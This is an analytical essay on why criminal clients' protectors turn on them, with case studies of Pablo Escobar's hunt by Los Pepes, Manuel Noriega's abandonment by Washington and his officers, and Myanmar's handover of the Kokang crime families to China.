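Suppose, using invented figures, that an associate earned $100,000 a month through Escobar and saw a 2 per cent chance each month that Escobar would have him killed. If he would pay $10m to avoid being killed, the danger would cost him $200,000 a month, twice what he earned. His continuation value, meaning what he expected to gain by staying, would be negative, so he would want to leave even if nobody offered to pay him to betray Escobar.

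This explains why an associate would leave Escobar, but not why he would hunt him. Running away is usually safer than attacking a man with hundreds of gunmen, but Escobar could send people after a deserter, or after the family and property he had left in Medellín. Another spell in prison for Escobar would not have ended the danger, since Galeano and Moncada had been killed during his last one. Los Pepes seem to have worried about this. In April 1993 they alleged that the government was negotiating Escobar's surrender, and officials had to deny it. A second deal might have suited a government that wanted the bombs to stop, but it would have been a disaster for former associates who had been killing Escobar's lieutenants.

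Cali's money explains the size of the hunt better than it explains why the hunt began. The cartel had money before 1992, and by Aguilar's account it was fighting Escobar before the state began to pursue him, but it allied with his former collaborators only in 1992. Until then it could not buy, or perhaps could not buy at a reasonable price, the help of men who knew his houses, his habits and his people. After the murders, some of these men wanted him dead whether or not Cali paid them. When a protector already wants his client dead, a rival does not need to outbid the client by much and may only need to cover expenses.

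State pressure was not new either, since the Colombian government had been at war with Escobar for much of the 1980s. The threat of extradition had, if anything, united the traffickers around him. The pressure after his escape was different because some senior police officers reportedly gave Los Pepes their tacit support, so criminals who attacked Escobar could hope that the police would not stop them. CIA analysts found no evidence that Gaviria would approve of this support, but they thought his demand for quick results might lead subordinates to rely on the group.

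The murders and the escape came so close together that we can't tell from the timing how much each contributed. Fear and revenge seem enough to explain why Don Berna's side turned on Escobar. The evidence on Castaño is thinner, and nothing in the American profile suggests that he was in particular danger from Escobar before he joined the hunt. He looks more like the seller in the inequality, since he had a use for leniency and something to trade for it. The same operation could therefore include both people who would have turned on Escobar for nothing and people who expected something in return.

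Once the hunt had started, each success made further betrayals more likely. An associate who heard that four lieutenants had died within weeks had to expect less money from Escobar and more danger from his enemies. Los Pepes also attacked Escobar's supporters and their property, which made sheltering him more dangerous for anyone who had not yet chosen a side. Escobar had long relied on being the most feared person in Medellín, but now he faced former employees who used his methods and had police support at least some of the time.

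A client who paid his partners well and did not kill them would not have given them these reasons to turn on him. Escobar's fall is therefore weak evidence that a reward alone would have made his inner circle sell him out. It is better evidence that a client who rules his protectors by fear can make betrayal the safer choice for them.

### What became of the hunters

Police commanders were promoted, as the simplest version of the theory predicts. Within three weeks of Escobar's death, the government chose General Octavio Vargas, who had headed the task force, to lead the national police. He replaced Gómez Padilla, who had resigned and, according to the embassy, was disturbed by the Cali cartel's influence in government. Colonel Hugo Martínez, the Search Bloc's commander, took over a police intelligence organisation in September 1994, despite allegations that he had been close to Los Pepes.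 Montenegro, who had carried Gaviria's message to Los Pepes, became head of the state security service in 1997.

Two weeks after Escobar's death, a letter in the name of the Extraditables, the group that had fought extradition for him, threatened to assassinate President Gaviria. The embassy reported that people saw the threat as retaliation for the killing and for the government's favouritism towards the Cali cartel. Gaviria was still in office the following June.

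Informing on Los Pepes was more dangerous. The attorney general's office had secretly paid Jaime Rincón Lezama, a former member of the Search Bloc, for information about the group. He supposedly named more than ten former colleagues as members before he disappeared in May 1993. The official he reported to had links to the Cali cartel, but the embassy thought it too early to rule out police involvement in his disappearance.

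Fidel Castaño's reward for helping to destroy Escobar, his former patron, was that nobody looked for him very hard. State Department analysts had expected that if he had carried Cali's bribes to senior officers, those officers were unlikely to search for him vigorously, because his arrest could have ruined them. He had gained protectors of his own, who had a reason to protect him because of what he knew.

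The hunt for Escobar does not explain all of this tolerance. American military intelligence thought the government's willingness to pursue Castaño might depend more on his usefulness against the guerrillas than on his drug trafficking. His ties to the army also predated Los Pepes. CIA informants linked the 1988 killings in Turbo to an army intelligence chief, according to El Espectador, and the judicial inquiries that led to the convictions never extended to the army. Castaño might have enjoyed some of the same impunity even if he had stayed out of the hunt.

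He died in 1994, according to a documentary that prosecutors played at a hearing in 2012 and that a record of the Rama Judicial summarises. His brother Carlos took command and in 1997 united the country's paramilitary groups as the United Self-Defense Forces of Colombia, or AUC. Colombia Reports counts Don Berna among the AUC's creators. The AUC committed massacres across the country, and for many years the security forces put up little or no resistance. Carlos was later killed, allegedly by Vicente, who is presumed dead.

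Don Berna outlived all three brothers. In 2003 the embassy heard that parts of the army supported a paramilitary force in Medellín made up of former leaders of Los Pepes. By February 2008 he was in custody and seeking a reduced sentence under a law for demobilised paramilitaries, and Colombia extradited him to the United States that May. In October 2026 Colombian prosecutors summoned him over the massacres of El Aro and La Granja, in an investigation that also involves former president Álvaro Uribe, according to El País' *Fiscalía citó a alias ‘Don Berna’ y ‘Julián Bolívar’ por investigación* (2026). He had been useful to the state for about a decade after Escobar's death, but later governments did not have to continue any tolerance this had earned him.

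The Cali leaders could expose the police, which seemed to give them the best security. In 1993 the embassy warned that evidence of the Search Bloc's misdeeds would be "a powerful tool" for them in negotiating their own surrender. But Escobar's death also left them as the most prominent traffickers in the country. They at first received light prison sentences after the campaign-money scandal, but the government sent them to the United States in 2004 and 2005.

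## Who abandoned Manuel Noriega, and why?

American agencies protected Manuel Noriega while Pablo Escobar's cartel was paying him for protection in Panama. He rose from head of military intelligence to commander of the armed forces, and from that post he controlled the country without being its president. Between his indictment in 1988 and the American invasion of December 1989, some of his officers tried twice to remove him, and other officers saved him both times.

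### What Noriega sold to Washington

Before Noriega's trial in Miami, the US government offered to concede that the Army and the CIA had paid him about $320,000. Noriega insisted the total was closer to $10m, according to *United States v. Noriega* (1997), in which the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction. A defence document described in the Los Angeles Times' *Noriega Papers Claim CIA Sent Him Millions* put the total at more than $11m, from a CIA slush fund. Noriega offered the jury no evidence of any payments. The trial judge had barred him from describing the work he did for the money, and he later argued that nobody would have believed the sums without those details.

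Part of the gap may come from what each side counted. Prosecutors said that Noriega first spoke of money paid to him, and later of money paid to Panama's government and "made available" to him. Investigators traced more than $23m to him, and the appeals court calculated that even counting the $10m he claimed from the United States, between $3m and $7m remained unexplained.

American tolerance was probably worth more to him than any of these sums. *Drugs, Law Enforcement and Foreign Policy* (1989), the report of Senator John Kerry's Subcommittee on Terrorism, Narcotics and International Operations, concludes that every American agency that dealt with Noriega "turned a blind eye to his corruption and drug dealing". His name appeared in more than 80 DEA files between 1970 and 1987, but the agency opened no follow-up investigation because it considered the reports hearsay.

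Noriega helped the US government in return for this tolerance. The DEA's head, John Lawn, told the subcommittee that Panama had granted every request his agency made about narcotics. During Operation Pisces, a three-year undercover investigation that ended in 1987, Panama made 40 arrests and seized $12m from accounts in 18 banks, according to Consortium News' *Missing the Real Noriega Story* (2017). Noriega also helped the Contras, the rebels the Reagan administration backed against Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and gave them $100,000 in July 1984.

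Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, testified that "high people in the U.S. government" had protected Noriega because he gathered intelligence for them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Indictment of Noriega Called 'Long Overdue'*. The prosecutors in Miami denied that any American official had authorised the crimes in the indictment. Both statements could be true, because officials could ignore his drug business without approving of it. Noriega did not need a promise from them as long as they still wanted his help. It is harder to establish who knew what, because the National Security Council ordered agencies to withhold their files from the congressional auditors working for Kerry.

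### What he sold to the cartel

Much of the evidence about Noriega's dealings with the Medellín cartel comes from traffickers and former aides, many of whom had their own charges to bargain over. Floyd Carlton, his personal pilot, testified to the Senate subcommittee that Escobar first offered Noriega $30,000 to $40,000 for each load of cocaine flown through Panama. Noriega demanded $100,000 in advance, and by the fourth flight he was getting $250,000. He could afford to refuse an offer because, unlike a protector with only one client, he had plenty of other income.

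Noriega could also betray a client and keep the client's business. Ramón Milián Rodríguez, a Miami accountant who laundered the cartel's money, said he agreed in 1979 to pay Noriega a commission of 0.5 to 10 per cent for guarding it. American customs officers arrested him in May 1983, and he believed Noriega had tipped off the DEA so that Noriega's own friends could take over the laundering.

An arrested launderer's suspicion would be weak evidence by itself, but that July a DEA agent wrote to thank Noriega for his help with the case. A customs official testified at the trial that Panama had given no help. The Los Angeles Times' *Noriega Prosecutors Withdraw Witness* (1992) reported that defence lawyers then showed him DEA documents praising Panama for alerting the agency to the case.

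The keep-or-sell inequality assumes that a protector who collects the reward gives up the client's future payments. But Noriega's money came from the cartel, which still had cash to launder after its accountant went to jail, so he could earn American gratitude and keep the income. He could also turn in traffickers who competed with the cartel without losing its payments. José Blandón, his former political adviser, said that the officer who dealt with the DEA on Noriega's behalf did turn in the cartel's competitors.

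### The raid in Darién

In the spring of 1984 the cartel's leaders fled to Panama after ordering the murder of Colombia's justice minister. One trafficker, José Cabrera, testified that they paid Noriega $5m for refuge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Noriega Aided Drug Barons, Witness Says*. The cartel was also setting up a cocaine laboratory in Darién, the Panamanian province that borders Colombia, and had paid millions more to protect it. In May Panamanian troops raided the laboratory, captured 23 people and seized the equipment.

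Carlton and Blandón told the Senate subcommittee that Noriega was behind the raid. By their account, he betrayed the people who had paid him because he feared that Washington would see him as the cartel's partner. American drug agents had been pressing him about the laboratory, and by then he was also sheltering the cartel's leaders.

Testimony at the trial suggested that the payment may not have reached Noriega. Ricardo Tribaldos, a go-between, said that the cartel had delivered $4m in wooden crates for Noriega's aide, Lieutenant Colonel Julián Melo. Melo left some of it with Tribaldos and his partners to pass on to Noriega later, and Tribaldos spent at least $160,000 of that on an apartment. After the raid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Witness Says Noriega Aide Received $4-Million Payoff* (1991), Melo swore to the cartel's men that he had paid Noriega, and suggested killing Noriega.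 Noriega later threw Melo out of the military for taking the payoffs. If Melo and his friends kept the money, the cartel had paid for protection that Noriega never agreed to provide.

In a third version, which Cayman Compass' *Castro testimony sought* (1991) attributes to the indictment, troops raided the laboratory "accidentally" and the cartel then demanded compensation. Noriega supposedly went to Havana, where Fidel Castro arranged a settlement under which Noriega refunded the protection money and released the prisoners. Blandón said that the cartel had been planning to assassinate Noriega until Castro intervened.

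Castro denied mediating. According to a newspaper report reposted by Cuban Exile Quarter (1992), a former CIA station chief named Winters testified that Noriega had told the agency about the Havana meeting in advance, and Winters's cables from the time gave a very different account from the prosecution's. This evidence makes it less likely that the trip was only about the laboratory, although the laboratory could easily have been one of several things Noriega discussed with Castro.

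The defence also had evidence that Noriega was working against the cartel at about the same time. In June 1984 his police arrested Eduardo Zambrano and turned him over to the United States. A DEA report described Zambrano as a lieutenant of the cartel leader Fabio Ochoa, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DEA Reports Show Noriega Targeted Drug Barons*. Prosecutors replied that Noriega was playing the two sides against each other. The appeals court thought the jury could reasonably have found that Noriega and his associates met cartel leaders about a "botched plan" for the laboratory, but it did not say in its ruling who ordered the raid or why.

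If Noriega did order it, he probably underestimated the danger of betraying only part of a client's business. The cartel had lost a laboratory, but its leaders were still free and could have him killed. Returning $5m would have been a cheap way to repair the relationship.

### Why he became less useful

Washington's view of Noriega began to change after September 1985, when Hugo Spadafora, a political opponent who had been publicly accusing him of working with Colombian traffickers, was tortured and beheaded. Several witnesses told the Senate subcommittee that Noriega's soldiers had done it on Noriega's orders. Common Dreams (2010) describes the murder as a turning point that made Noriega a liability.

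But Noriega's help with Nicaragua still counted for more. William Casey, the CIA's director, did not mention drugs when he met Noriega that November, and later justified this by citing Noriega's valuable support in Central America. On 12 June 1986 the New York Times published a long front-page article about Noriega's drug dealing that quoted American officials. The State Department then commissioned an investigation, which concluded that Noriega must know about the trafficking and was probably taking a share. According to Francis McNeil, a senior intelligence official at the department, the government nevertheless decided to put Noriega "on the shelf until Nicaragua was settled". Elliott Abrams, the department's head of Latin American affairs, denied this.

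Noriega seems to have realized he needed to offer more. In August 1986 he proposed, through a representative, to assassinate the Sandinista leaders if Washington would help clean up his image and resume military sales to Panama. Oliver North, the White House aide who ran the secret support for the Contras, replied that American law forbade the assassinations. North's superior, John Poindexter, was more interested in sabotage. In September North met Noriega in London, and Noriega agreed to act against an oil refinery, an airport and a port facility. These details are unusually reliable because the US government accepted them as fact at North's trial.

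The arrangement depended on a few officials, who were soon gone. North and Poindexter lost their jobs in November 1986, when the Iran-Contra scandal exposed secret arms sales to Iran and the use of the proceeds to fund the Contras. Casey died the following May. Support for the Contra war was also falling, and on 3 February 1988 the House of Representatives rejected Reagan's request for more aid to the Contras. A grand jury in Miami indicted Noriega the next day, and another in Tampa indicted him that month. Prosecutors had been working on the Miami case for months, so the timing was a coincidence, but by then few officials had a strong reason to stop them.

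In 1986 Carlton offered to tell the DEA about Noriega's drug dealing, money laundering and assassinations. He testified that the agents became upset when he mentioned Noriega's name, and that he decided it was too dangerous to say more. The DEA says he never mentioned the name. If his account is right, the agency most likely to want his information was still protecting Noriega. Carlton was later arrested on drug charges and became a principal witness before the grand jury that indicted Noriega.

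The rest of the government turned against Noriega gradually. Lawn wrote him a warm letter on 27 May 1987. In June the Senate voted 84 to 2 for a resolution calling on him to give up his duties while an independent inquiry investigated him, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. McNeil said that the State Department was trying to keep its distance from Noriega while the Pentagon and the CIA were sending encouraging signals. Less than eight weeks before the indictment, Lawn told Daniel Murphy, a retired admiral, that there was not enough evidence to indict him.

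Murphy, who said he went as a private businessman, visited Noriega twice in 1987 and suggested reforms that might improve relations with Washington. According to Blandón, Noriega took this as an official message that he could stay in power until February 1989 if he accepted the reforms. Noriega had long been able to ignore the harsher messages from Washington and deal with the officials who sent softer ones. That stopped working once prosecutors could charge him without the agreement of the CIA or the Pentagon. A client who relies on a large government for protection may need several agencies to leave him alone, since a single agency can bring charges.

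Kerry's hearings on Noriega began just after the indictments, and his subcommittee's report did not appear until April 1989. Both came too late to explain why Washington abandoned Noriega, though they must have made a quiet reconciliation harder.

### Two years of pressure

Panama's president, Eric Arturo Delvalle, was the first prominent Panamanian to act on the indictments. He dismissed Noriega from his command in February 1988, but Noriega refused to go, and the legislature removed Delvalle instead. In March a group of officers attempted a coup, which failed because others defended Noriega. The United States continued to recognise Delvalle as president, froze Panamanian government money in American banks, and in April banned Americans from paying Noriega's government.

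In May 1988 Reagan's negotiators offered to have the charges dropped if Noriega gave up power and left Panama for a time, but the talks collapsed on 25 May. Noriega had good reasons to distrust the offer. Vice President George Bush, who was running to succeed Reagan, publicly opposed dropping the charges, and Noriega could not have held the next administration to the promise once he had given up his army. Without the army, he would also have had no protection against the many people he had cheated.

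Noriega annulled a presidential election in May 1989, after observers reported that the opposition had won. In September the United States broke off diplomatic relations and tightened its sanctions, according to ARSOF History's *The Path to War in Panama*. On 3 October Major Moisés Giroldi and other officers captured Noriega at his headquarters. Giroldi had helped defeat the March 1988 coup, so Noriega had little reason to suspect him.

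The rebels held Noriega for several hours, with American troops nearby. They did not hand him over, and accounts differ on whether they refused or the Americans were too slow to take him. Then loyal units arrived and freed him, and his men killed Giroldi. Noriega claimed that the United States had paid the plotters $1m. The Los Angeles Times could not confirm this in *U.S. Paid Panama Plotters $1 Million, Noriega Says*, and any such payment did not get him handed over.

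Two days later the Senate voted 74 to 25 to set aside a proposal authorising Bush, by then president, to remove Noriega by force, according to Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 228* (1989). The vote would not have reassured an officer considering another coup.

### Why most officers stayed

Noriega kept control of the armed forces through nearly two years of indictments, sanctions and diplomatic isolation. Many senior officers had a share in his businesses. Carlton and Blandón named a dozen of them to the Senate subcommittee, including the officers in charge of transport, investigations and several regions. The sanctions hurt Panama's economy, but presumably hurt smuggling income less. These officers could also expect to lose their posts if Noriega fell, and some had reason to fear American charges.

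Overthrowing Noriega was also extremely dangerous. An officer had to trust other plotters not to inform on him, and then defeat every unit that stayed loyal. He could collect a reward only if the coup succeeded, and he could be killed if it failed. Giroldi's death must have made the risk look worse.

This apparent loyalty came partly from selection. Noriega purged the officer corps after the first coup, so the men still serving in late 1989 were those he had decided to trust. Giroldi's revolt showed that he could be wrong about them. Still, pressure alone had not persuaded the loyal officers to give him up by the time the American government lost patience.

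### The invasion and the Vatican's embassy

On 15 December 1989 Noriega declared that Panama and the United States were in a state of war. Panamanian soldiers killed an American marine officer the next day, and on 17 December Bush ordered the invasion, which began on the 20th. Almost 26,000 American personnel took part, according to a brochure Phillips wrote for the army's historical centre. Capturing Noriega was one of Bush's four stated aims. The fighting caused what the appeals court called "significant casualties and property loss" among Panamanian civilians, far more harm than a handover by his own officers would have done.

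Noriega escaped the first assault. Washington offered $1m for help in capturing him, but he stayed hidden for four days, until he took refuge in the Vatican's embassy on Christmas Eve. This is weak evidence that the reward was ineffective, because four days is a short time and anyone who knew where he was may have been too frightened to go out and report it during the invasion.

American troops surrounded the Vatican's embassy and played loud rock music at it. The Vatican refused to hand Noriega over to what it called an occupying power, but its ambassador, José Sebastián Laboa, urged him to leave. On 3 January 1990 Noriega walked out and surrendered. Because Laboa had persuaded him to go without formally delivering him, the siege ended and the Vatican kept its reputation for not surrendering people who sought refuge. By then Noriega had no army and little to offer anyone else who might shelter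 him.

### Informing after the fall

Former aides who had protected Noriega now had more to gain from prosecutors than from him. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Aide Tells How Noriega Built Up Power* (1991) reported that Luis del Cid, once a close military aide, pleaded guilty to one conspiracy charge in December 1990 and testified that he had personally given Noriega cash from Colombian traffickers. The prosecution called more than forty witnesses, and in April 1992 the jury convicted Noriega on eight of ten counts. The judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

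The Cali cartel may also have paid one of the witnesses against Noriega. Prosecutors wanted testimony from Ricardo Bilonick, the nominal owner of an airline that the rival Medellín cartel had used, but could not get him to surrender. They agreed to seek a shorter sentence for Lucho Santacruz Echeverri, a Cali associate, if he could help bring Bilonick in. Bilonick surrendered and testified. After Noriega's conviction, an informant said that he had delivered $250,000 from the Cali cartel to Bilonick before Bilonick surrendered, and another $1m to Bilonick's wife after the testimony.

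Bilonick denied the payment. The appeals court treated it as unproven, although it criticised the government for coming close to "willful blindness". The court refused a new trial because Bilonick's evidence mainly supported what other witnesses had said about the airline. If the informant was telling the truth, Bilonick received both cartel cash and the prospect of government leniency for testifying against Noriega.

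A few officers remained loyal when Noriega could no longer reward them. One defence witness, who denied that Noriega trafficked in drugs, had once risked his life to protect him from a coup. A former major named Castrell spoke to the imprisoned general by phone every day. He told Miami New Times, in *Getting to Know the Major*, that he did so out of gratitude, admiration and sympathy, with no economic interest.

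## How did China get the Kokang crime families handed over?

China pressured Myanmar's military government into handing over members of the families who ran Kokang, a district slightly smaller than Rhode Island that borders China's Yunnan province. The families were allies of the army, which had protected them since 2009. Chinese pressure worked within months, whereas nearly two years of American pressure failed to make Noriega's officers deliver him. The army handed over the first family members in November 2023, while it was losing a battle for the district, and more senior ones after it had lost.

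### The bargain of 2009

Kokang's people are mostly ethnic Chinese, and its militias grew out of a communist rebel movement that China once supported. When the movement split in 1989, one of its leaders, Peng Jiasheng, agreed to a ceasefire with Myanmar's government and kept his troops, who became the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA). *China and the Myanmar Civil War* (Yamaguchi, 2024) explains that the government later tried to put such militias under central control and that Peng refused. In 2009 Myanmar's army attacked him, his subordinate Bai Suocheng rebelled, and Peng went into exile.

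The army rewarded Bai with control of Kokang, on terms that the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) described in 2022. Bai and the leaders of three other clans formed a Border Guard Force, one of several militias of former rebels under the army's command. In exchange, the army let them rule the district and run whatever illicit businesses they liked, although it had justified its attack as a campaign against drug trafficking. Min Aung Hlaing, the general who led the attack, later became head of the armed forces and seized national power in a coup in February 2021.

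The coup made the families more useful to the army. Their police helped put down resistance to the junta, their leaders held positions in the army's political party, and their contacts in Yunnan helped reopen border trade. Liu Zhengxiang, chairman of the Fully Light conglomerate, gave about $1m to Buddhist foundations and donated to the junta's public works. In December 2021 Min Aung Hlaing gave him one of the state's highest honours.

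The army probably received money from the fraud as well. Yamaguchi writes that the operators shared their profits with the military, while CBS News' *China sentences 3 people to death for running brutal scam centers* cites experts who believe the profits went to the army's militia allies. Neither gives a figure for the army's share. Much of what the families gave the army was military help. They held a stretch of the Chinese border for it and kept out the MNDAA, which wanted that territory back.

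The families also sold protection. They provided buildings and guards for outside criminals, whom Chinese police call "financiers", who moved in and ran frauds. Jason Tower, who headed USIP's work on Myanmar, says in The Record's *Crime bosses behind Myanmar cyber ‘fraud dens’ handed over to Chinese government* (2024) that the families' online casinos began to turn into large fraud operations in 2017, and that the operators used forced labour on a mass scale during the pandemic. He estimates that the families controlled more than 200 compounds, which held over 20,000 people.

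The Wei family had 14 large compounds, according to a state television report summarised in IT之家's *缅北魏家犯罪集团一审 3 人被判死刑，五年诈骗金额近 60 亿元* (2026). The family collected rent and taxes from the financiers and ransoms of up to 300,000 yuan (about $42,000) from captive workers. Wei Chaoren went into politics, his brother Wei Huairen controlled the border guards, and the next generation ran the businesses.

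Liu Zhengxiang had less political power than the others. According to HK01's *緬北｢果敢首富｣劉家犯罪細節曝光 販毒起家開公司成發展最快園區*, which relays Chinese investigators' account, he hired retired Myanmar officials to build connections for him.

Chinese officials had tolerated the families too. USIP found in 2022 that the Kokang leaders had close ties to local Communist Party officials in Yunnan, and that Chinese gamblers could still pay a Fully Light casino through a Chinese payment platform. It asked whether Beijing was tolerating the families because they helped with its trade plans. If so, nobody had promised them that Beijing would continue to do so.

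### Chinese demands and the Wa handovers

In May 2023 China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, visited Myanmar's junta leader, Min Aung Hlaing, and reportedly urged him to do more against the fraud compounds. In September a Chinese deputy minister told Myanmar's police chief that a major crackdown was coming and that China expected help. Crisis Group's *Scam Centres and Ceasefires* (2024) describes both meetings. The junta did almost nothing. Its officials complained on Chinese television that the media had exaggerated the problem, and suggested that China send tourists instead of police.

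China had more success with other protectors. The Wa and Mong La areas, also on China's border, have their own armies and are largely independent of Myanmar's government. They use Chinese currency, electricity and internet services, so China could cut off much of what they depended on. USIP reported that the two areas expelled 1,207 people from their fraud compounds to China in mid-September. China then issued warrants for two senior Wa officials, both relatives of the Wa leader Bao Youxiang, and detained the deputy commander of the Wa army while he was visiting China. The Wa raided more than 40 compounds and handed over another 4,000 people, along with tens of thousands of computers and phones.

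In terms of the keep-or-sell inequality, China had put so much pressure on the Wa leaders that they would lose far more by sheltering the fraud operators than the operators could pay them, and more than they would lose by giving these clients up. There is no sign that China had to offer them anything beyond relief from that pressure. But the Wa leaders lost fairly little by giving up compound workers, many of whom were there against their will. Bao stripped his two wanted relatives of their positions, a much smaller step than delivering them to a Chinese court.

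China tried a similar approach in Kokang. It invited prominent people across the border and arrested them. Crisis Group says this happened at a trade fair on 1 October, while USIP says it happened at a marathon and folk festival in September. USIP counted eleven people arrested, including Liu Zhengqi, the chief executive of Fully Light. Yet by mid-October the Kokang authorities had released only 377 of the 20,000 to 30,000 people USIP thought they were holding.

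The arrests hurt the families, but China also had to persuade the junta, which protected them. The junta did not depend on Chinese electricity the way the Wa did, and it was not fond of China. Min Aung Hlaing had fought a Chinese-backed force in Kokang in 2009 and had created the Border Guard Force there. As long as the Border Guard Force held the district for him, he could tolerate Chinese complaints about fraud.

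### The shooting and the rebel offensive

On 20 October 2023, guards shot at workers from Crouching Tiger Villa, a Kokang compound that belonged to the Ming family. *Scam kingpins who ran billion-dollar criminal empire sentenced to death in China* (Regan, 2025) cites Chinese state television as saying that the Mings were moving the workers under armed guard because someone had warned them of a police raid. So a week before its downfall began, the family was apparently still getting the kind of tip that protectors sell.

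A prominent Chinese commentator claimed that four undercover Chinese police officers were among the dead, and many accounts have repeated this. A senior police official from Wenzhou later denied it, saying that all four dead and all four wounded came from the compound, according to HK01's *中國警打擊緬北｢四大家族｣ 查｢臥虎山莊｣槍擊案 護送3遺體歸國*.

A week after the shooting, on 27 October, the MNDAA and two allied rebel armies attacked the junta's positions along the border in an offensive they named Operation 1027, after the date. Peng Jiasheng had died in 2022, and his son Peng Deren now led the MNDAA, which wanted to retake the territory it had lost in 2009. The rebels also promised to wipe out the fraud industry. Crisis Group thinks they almost certainly made this promise to win Beijing over.

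Beijing tacitly accepted the offensive. The MNDAA got its weapons from China through the Wa army, according to Yamaguchi, and could hardly have launched an offensive this large against China's wishes. Once the fighting began, Chinese diplomats mainly told the junta to show restraint and hand over fraud suspects, and put little pressure on the rebels to stop until they had taken most of what they wanted.

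But China's acceptance of the attack doesn't mean China ordered it. The rebels were reportedly already planning the attack in June, so the October shooting did not cause it, though the shooting may have made Beijing less willing to restrain them. Yamaguchi thinks Peng Deren was trying to win China's favour rather than taking its orders. Peng had his organisation study Xi Jinping's writings, and he blamed Bai Suocheng's faction for the fraud.

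The families were in danger because their protector now had to defend itself as well as them. By early November the rebels had overrun more than 100 of the army's outposts. China's minister of public security, Wang Xiaohong, had arrived in Myanmar on 31 October, and Min Aung Hlaing promised him that he would deal with the fraud compounds before the end of the year. Min Aung Hlaing had ignored the same request for about five months before the rebels attacked.

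### Giving up one family to keep the others

On 12 November Chinese police issued warrants for Ming Xuechang, the head of the Ming family, and for his son, daughter and granddaughter. USIP reported that Myanmar's army immediately sent a large force to hunt for him, although he was one of its militia leaders. Three days later he was dead, and by 16 November his three relatives were in Chinese custody.

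Myanmar's state media said that Ming had killed himself, but the MNDAA said that the soldiers had executed him. The army had a possible motive, since Ming could have told Chinese investigators which officers he had paid. The MNDAA was at war with the army, so it also had good reason to accuse the soldiers. The published evidence does not show which account is true.

The army gave up the Mings quickly in November, while it was still fighting for Kokang, because they were one client among several and the shooting had made them unusually hard to defend. *The Fall of the Kokang Cyber Scam Families in Northern Myanmar* (Tan, 2024) puts them outside the district's four biggest families, although Chinese state media usually count them among the four. By handing them over, the army could show China some results and still have the Bai, Wei and Liu families to help it hold the district. Mexican police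 running protection rackets had similarly turned in some traffickers while protecting others.

On 10 December, police in three Chinese provinces and cities published warrants for ten more people, most of them current or former Kokang officials. Nine came from the Bai, Wei and Liu families, including Bai Suocheng, and the tenth, Xu Laofa, led a smaller group.

The army had much more to lose from these warrants than from the Ming warrants. It could not hold what remained of Kokang without the militia leaders, so handing them over meant giving up the district. USIP expected the handover to also alarm the army's other border militias, in Karen and Kachin States, which ran criminal businesses under the same kind of arrangement. In the inequality, that alarm is part of L, the protector's losses from betrayal.

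Refusing was also risky for the junta. It needed Chinese help to stop the rebel advance, and the MNDAA might catch the wanted leaders first and hand them over itself. When a rival can deliver the same client, a protector has to act first to collect the enforcement reward. The rebel advance also made Bai less worth keeping, because it shortened the time he could be useful to the junta.

### The fall of Laukkai

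Chinese police issued the December warrants while Chinese officials were hosting talks between the junta and the rebels in Kunming. According to USIP, China wanted the army to hand over Kokang peacefully in return for an end to the offensive and safe passage for its troops, and used the warrants to pressure the army to agree. The army did not leave by its 31 December deadline, and the rebels attacked again.

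The army gave up Laukkai, Kokang's main town, on 4 and 5 January 2024. Almost 2,400 soldiers and family members, including six brigadier generals, left under a negotiated withdrawal. Crisis Group calls it the most significant surrender in the history of Myanmar's military. A Chinese deputy foreign minister, Sun Weidong, was in Myanmar on 4 January, and Yamaguchi thinks Sun probably used the visit to get the junta's consent to losing the district. If so, the junta punished its commanders for a loss it had agreed to. Courts martial tried six senior officers for mutiny and insubordination, and reportedly sentenced three of them to death.

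A ceasefire followed on 11 January. By then the families had lost their land and compounds, and they were of little use to the army. On 30 January, 51 days after the warrants, a plane carried Bai Suocheng and nine other suspects to Kunming.

The two delays are the best evidence of what the army was weighing. It gave up the Mings within four days because it could do without them. It kept the leaders it needed for Kokang through seven weeks of Chinese demands, and handed them over 25 days after the district fell. This order of events is what one would expect from a protector that gives up clients once they are no longer useful, although finding and arresting people also takes time, and some of the leaders may have been hard to catch during the war.

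### Who handed over whom

The army led the hunt for the Mings, and the three surviving Mings reached China seven weeks before the rebels took the town of Laukkai. News reports often credit the rebels with the handover. Știrile ProTV's *Primii şefi ai mafiei din Myanmar, care au fost executaţi de China*, for example, says the ethnic militias that captured Laukkai detained the Mings and handed them to China, which cannot be right as stated given those dates. The rebels may still have played some part, since Chinese police, according to HK01, credit the transfer to "all parties" in Myanmar.

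Crisis Group attributes the January handover to the junta and notes that the prisoners included businessmen close to Min Aung Hlaing. ECNS's *5 Myanmar gang members sentenced* (2026) says that Myanmar police captured Xu Laofa that month and handed him over. The rebels held all of Kokang by then, so the army no longer needed any leader who had fled to its territory for protection.

Of the ten people on the plane, Tan names only six from the December list: Bai Suocheng, his son Bai Yingcang, Wei Huairen, Liu Zhengxiang, Liu Zhengmao and Xu Laofa. The other four were suspects in the October shooting. Crisis Group and some others assumed that the passengers were the ten people on the list. The Record names Wei Chaoren instead of his brother Wei Huairen, but a Chinese court later sentenced Wei Huairen, which supports Tan's version.

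The remaining four on the list, Bai Yinglan, Wei Rong, Wei Qingsong and Liu Jiguang, were still at large in February 2024. Global Times' *Chinese courts sentence three Myanmar-based Wei family crime group members to death* (2026) reports that the authorities are handling Wei Rong and Wei Qingsong "in separate cases", but doesn't say whether either is in custody. So the junta delivered the best-known figures but not everyone on the list. It may not have known where the others were, or it may have seen some advantage in having something left to offer.

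### How much did money matter?

China offered bounties of $14,000 to $70,000 for the Mings. The smallest was less than the top price of one captive worker in a Wei compound. Chinese courts later found that the Bai group's frauds and casinos had involved more than 29 billion yuan (about $4.1bn), according to Evelyn, a reporter for the Chinese news service ECNS. That is more than 50,000 times the largest Ming bounty.

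The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The 29 billion yuan is what passed through the frauds and casinos, so the family's profit must have been lower, and the army's share was lower still. A bounty is also meant to tempt poorly paid insiders, not the army. But the accounts of the captures credit soldiers and police, and none mentions a paid informer.

The prospect of better relations with China may have persuaded the junta. Border trade was worth nearly $4bn a year, and the fighting had cut it off. China could talk to the rebel armies when the junta could not. It could also block action at the UN Security Council, and in December 2022 it had shown its displeasure by letting the Council pass its first resolution on Myanmar. Chinese academics told Crisis Group that, for these reasons, the junta could not risk alienating Beijing.

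However, the junta had also needed Chinese trade and diplomatic cover throughout the summer of 2023, when it refused to hand over the families, so the benefits of pleasing China do not explain the change on their own. The offensive destroyed most of the families' value to the army. It also made Chinese mediation urgent, because only China seemed able to stop the rebels.

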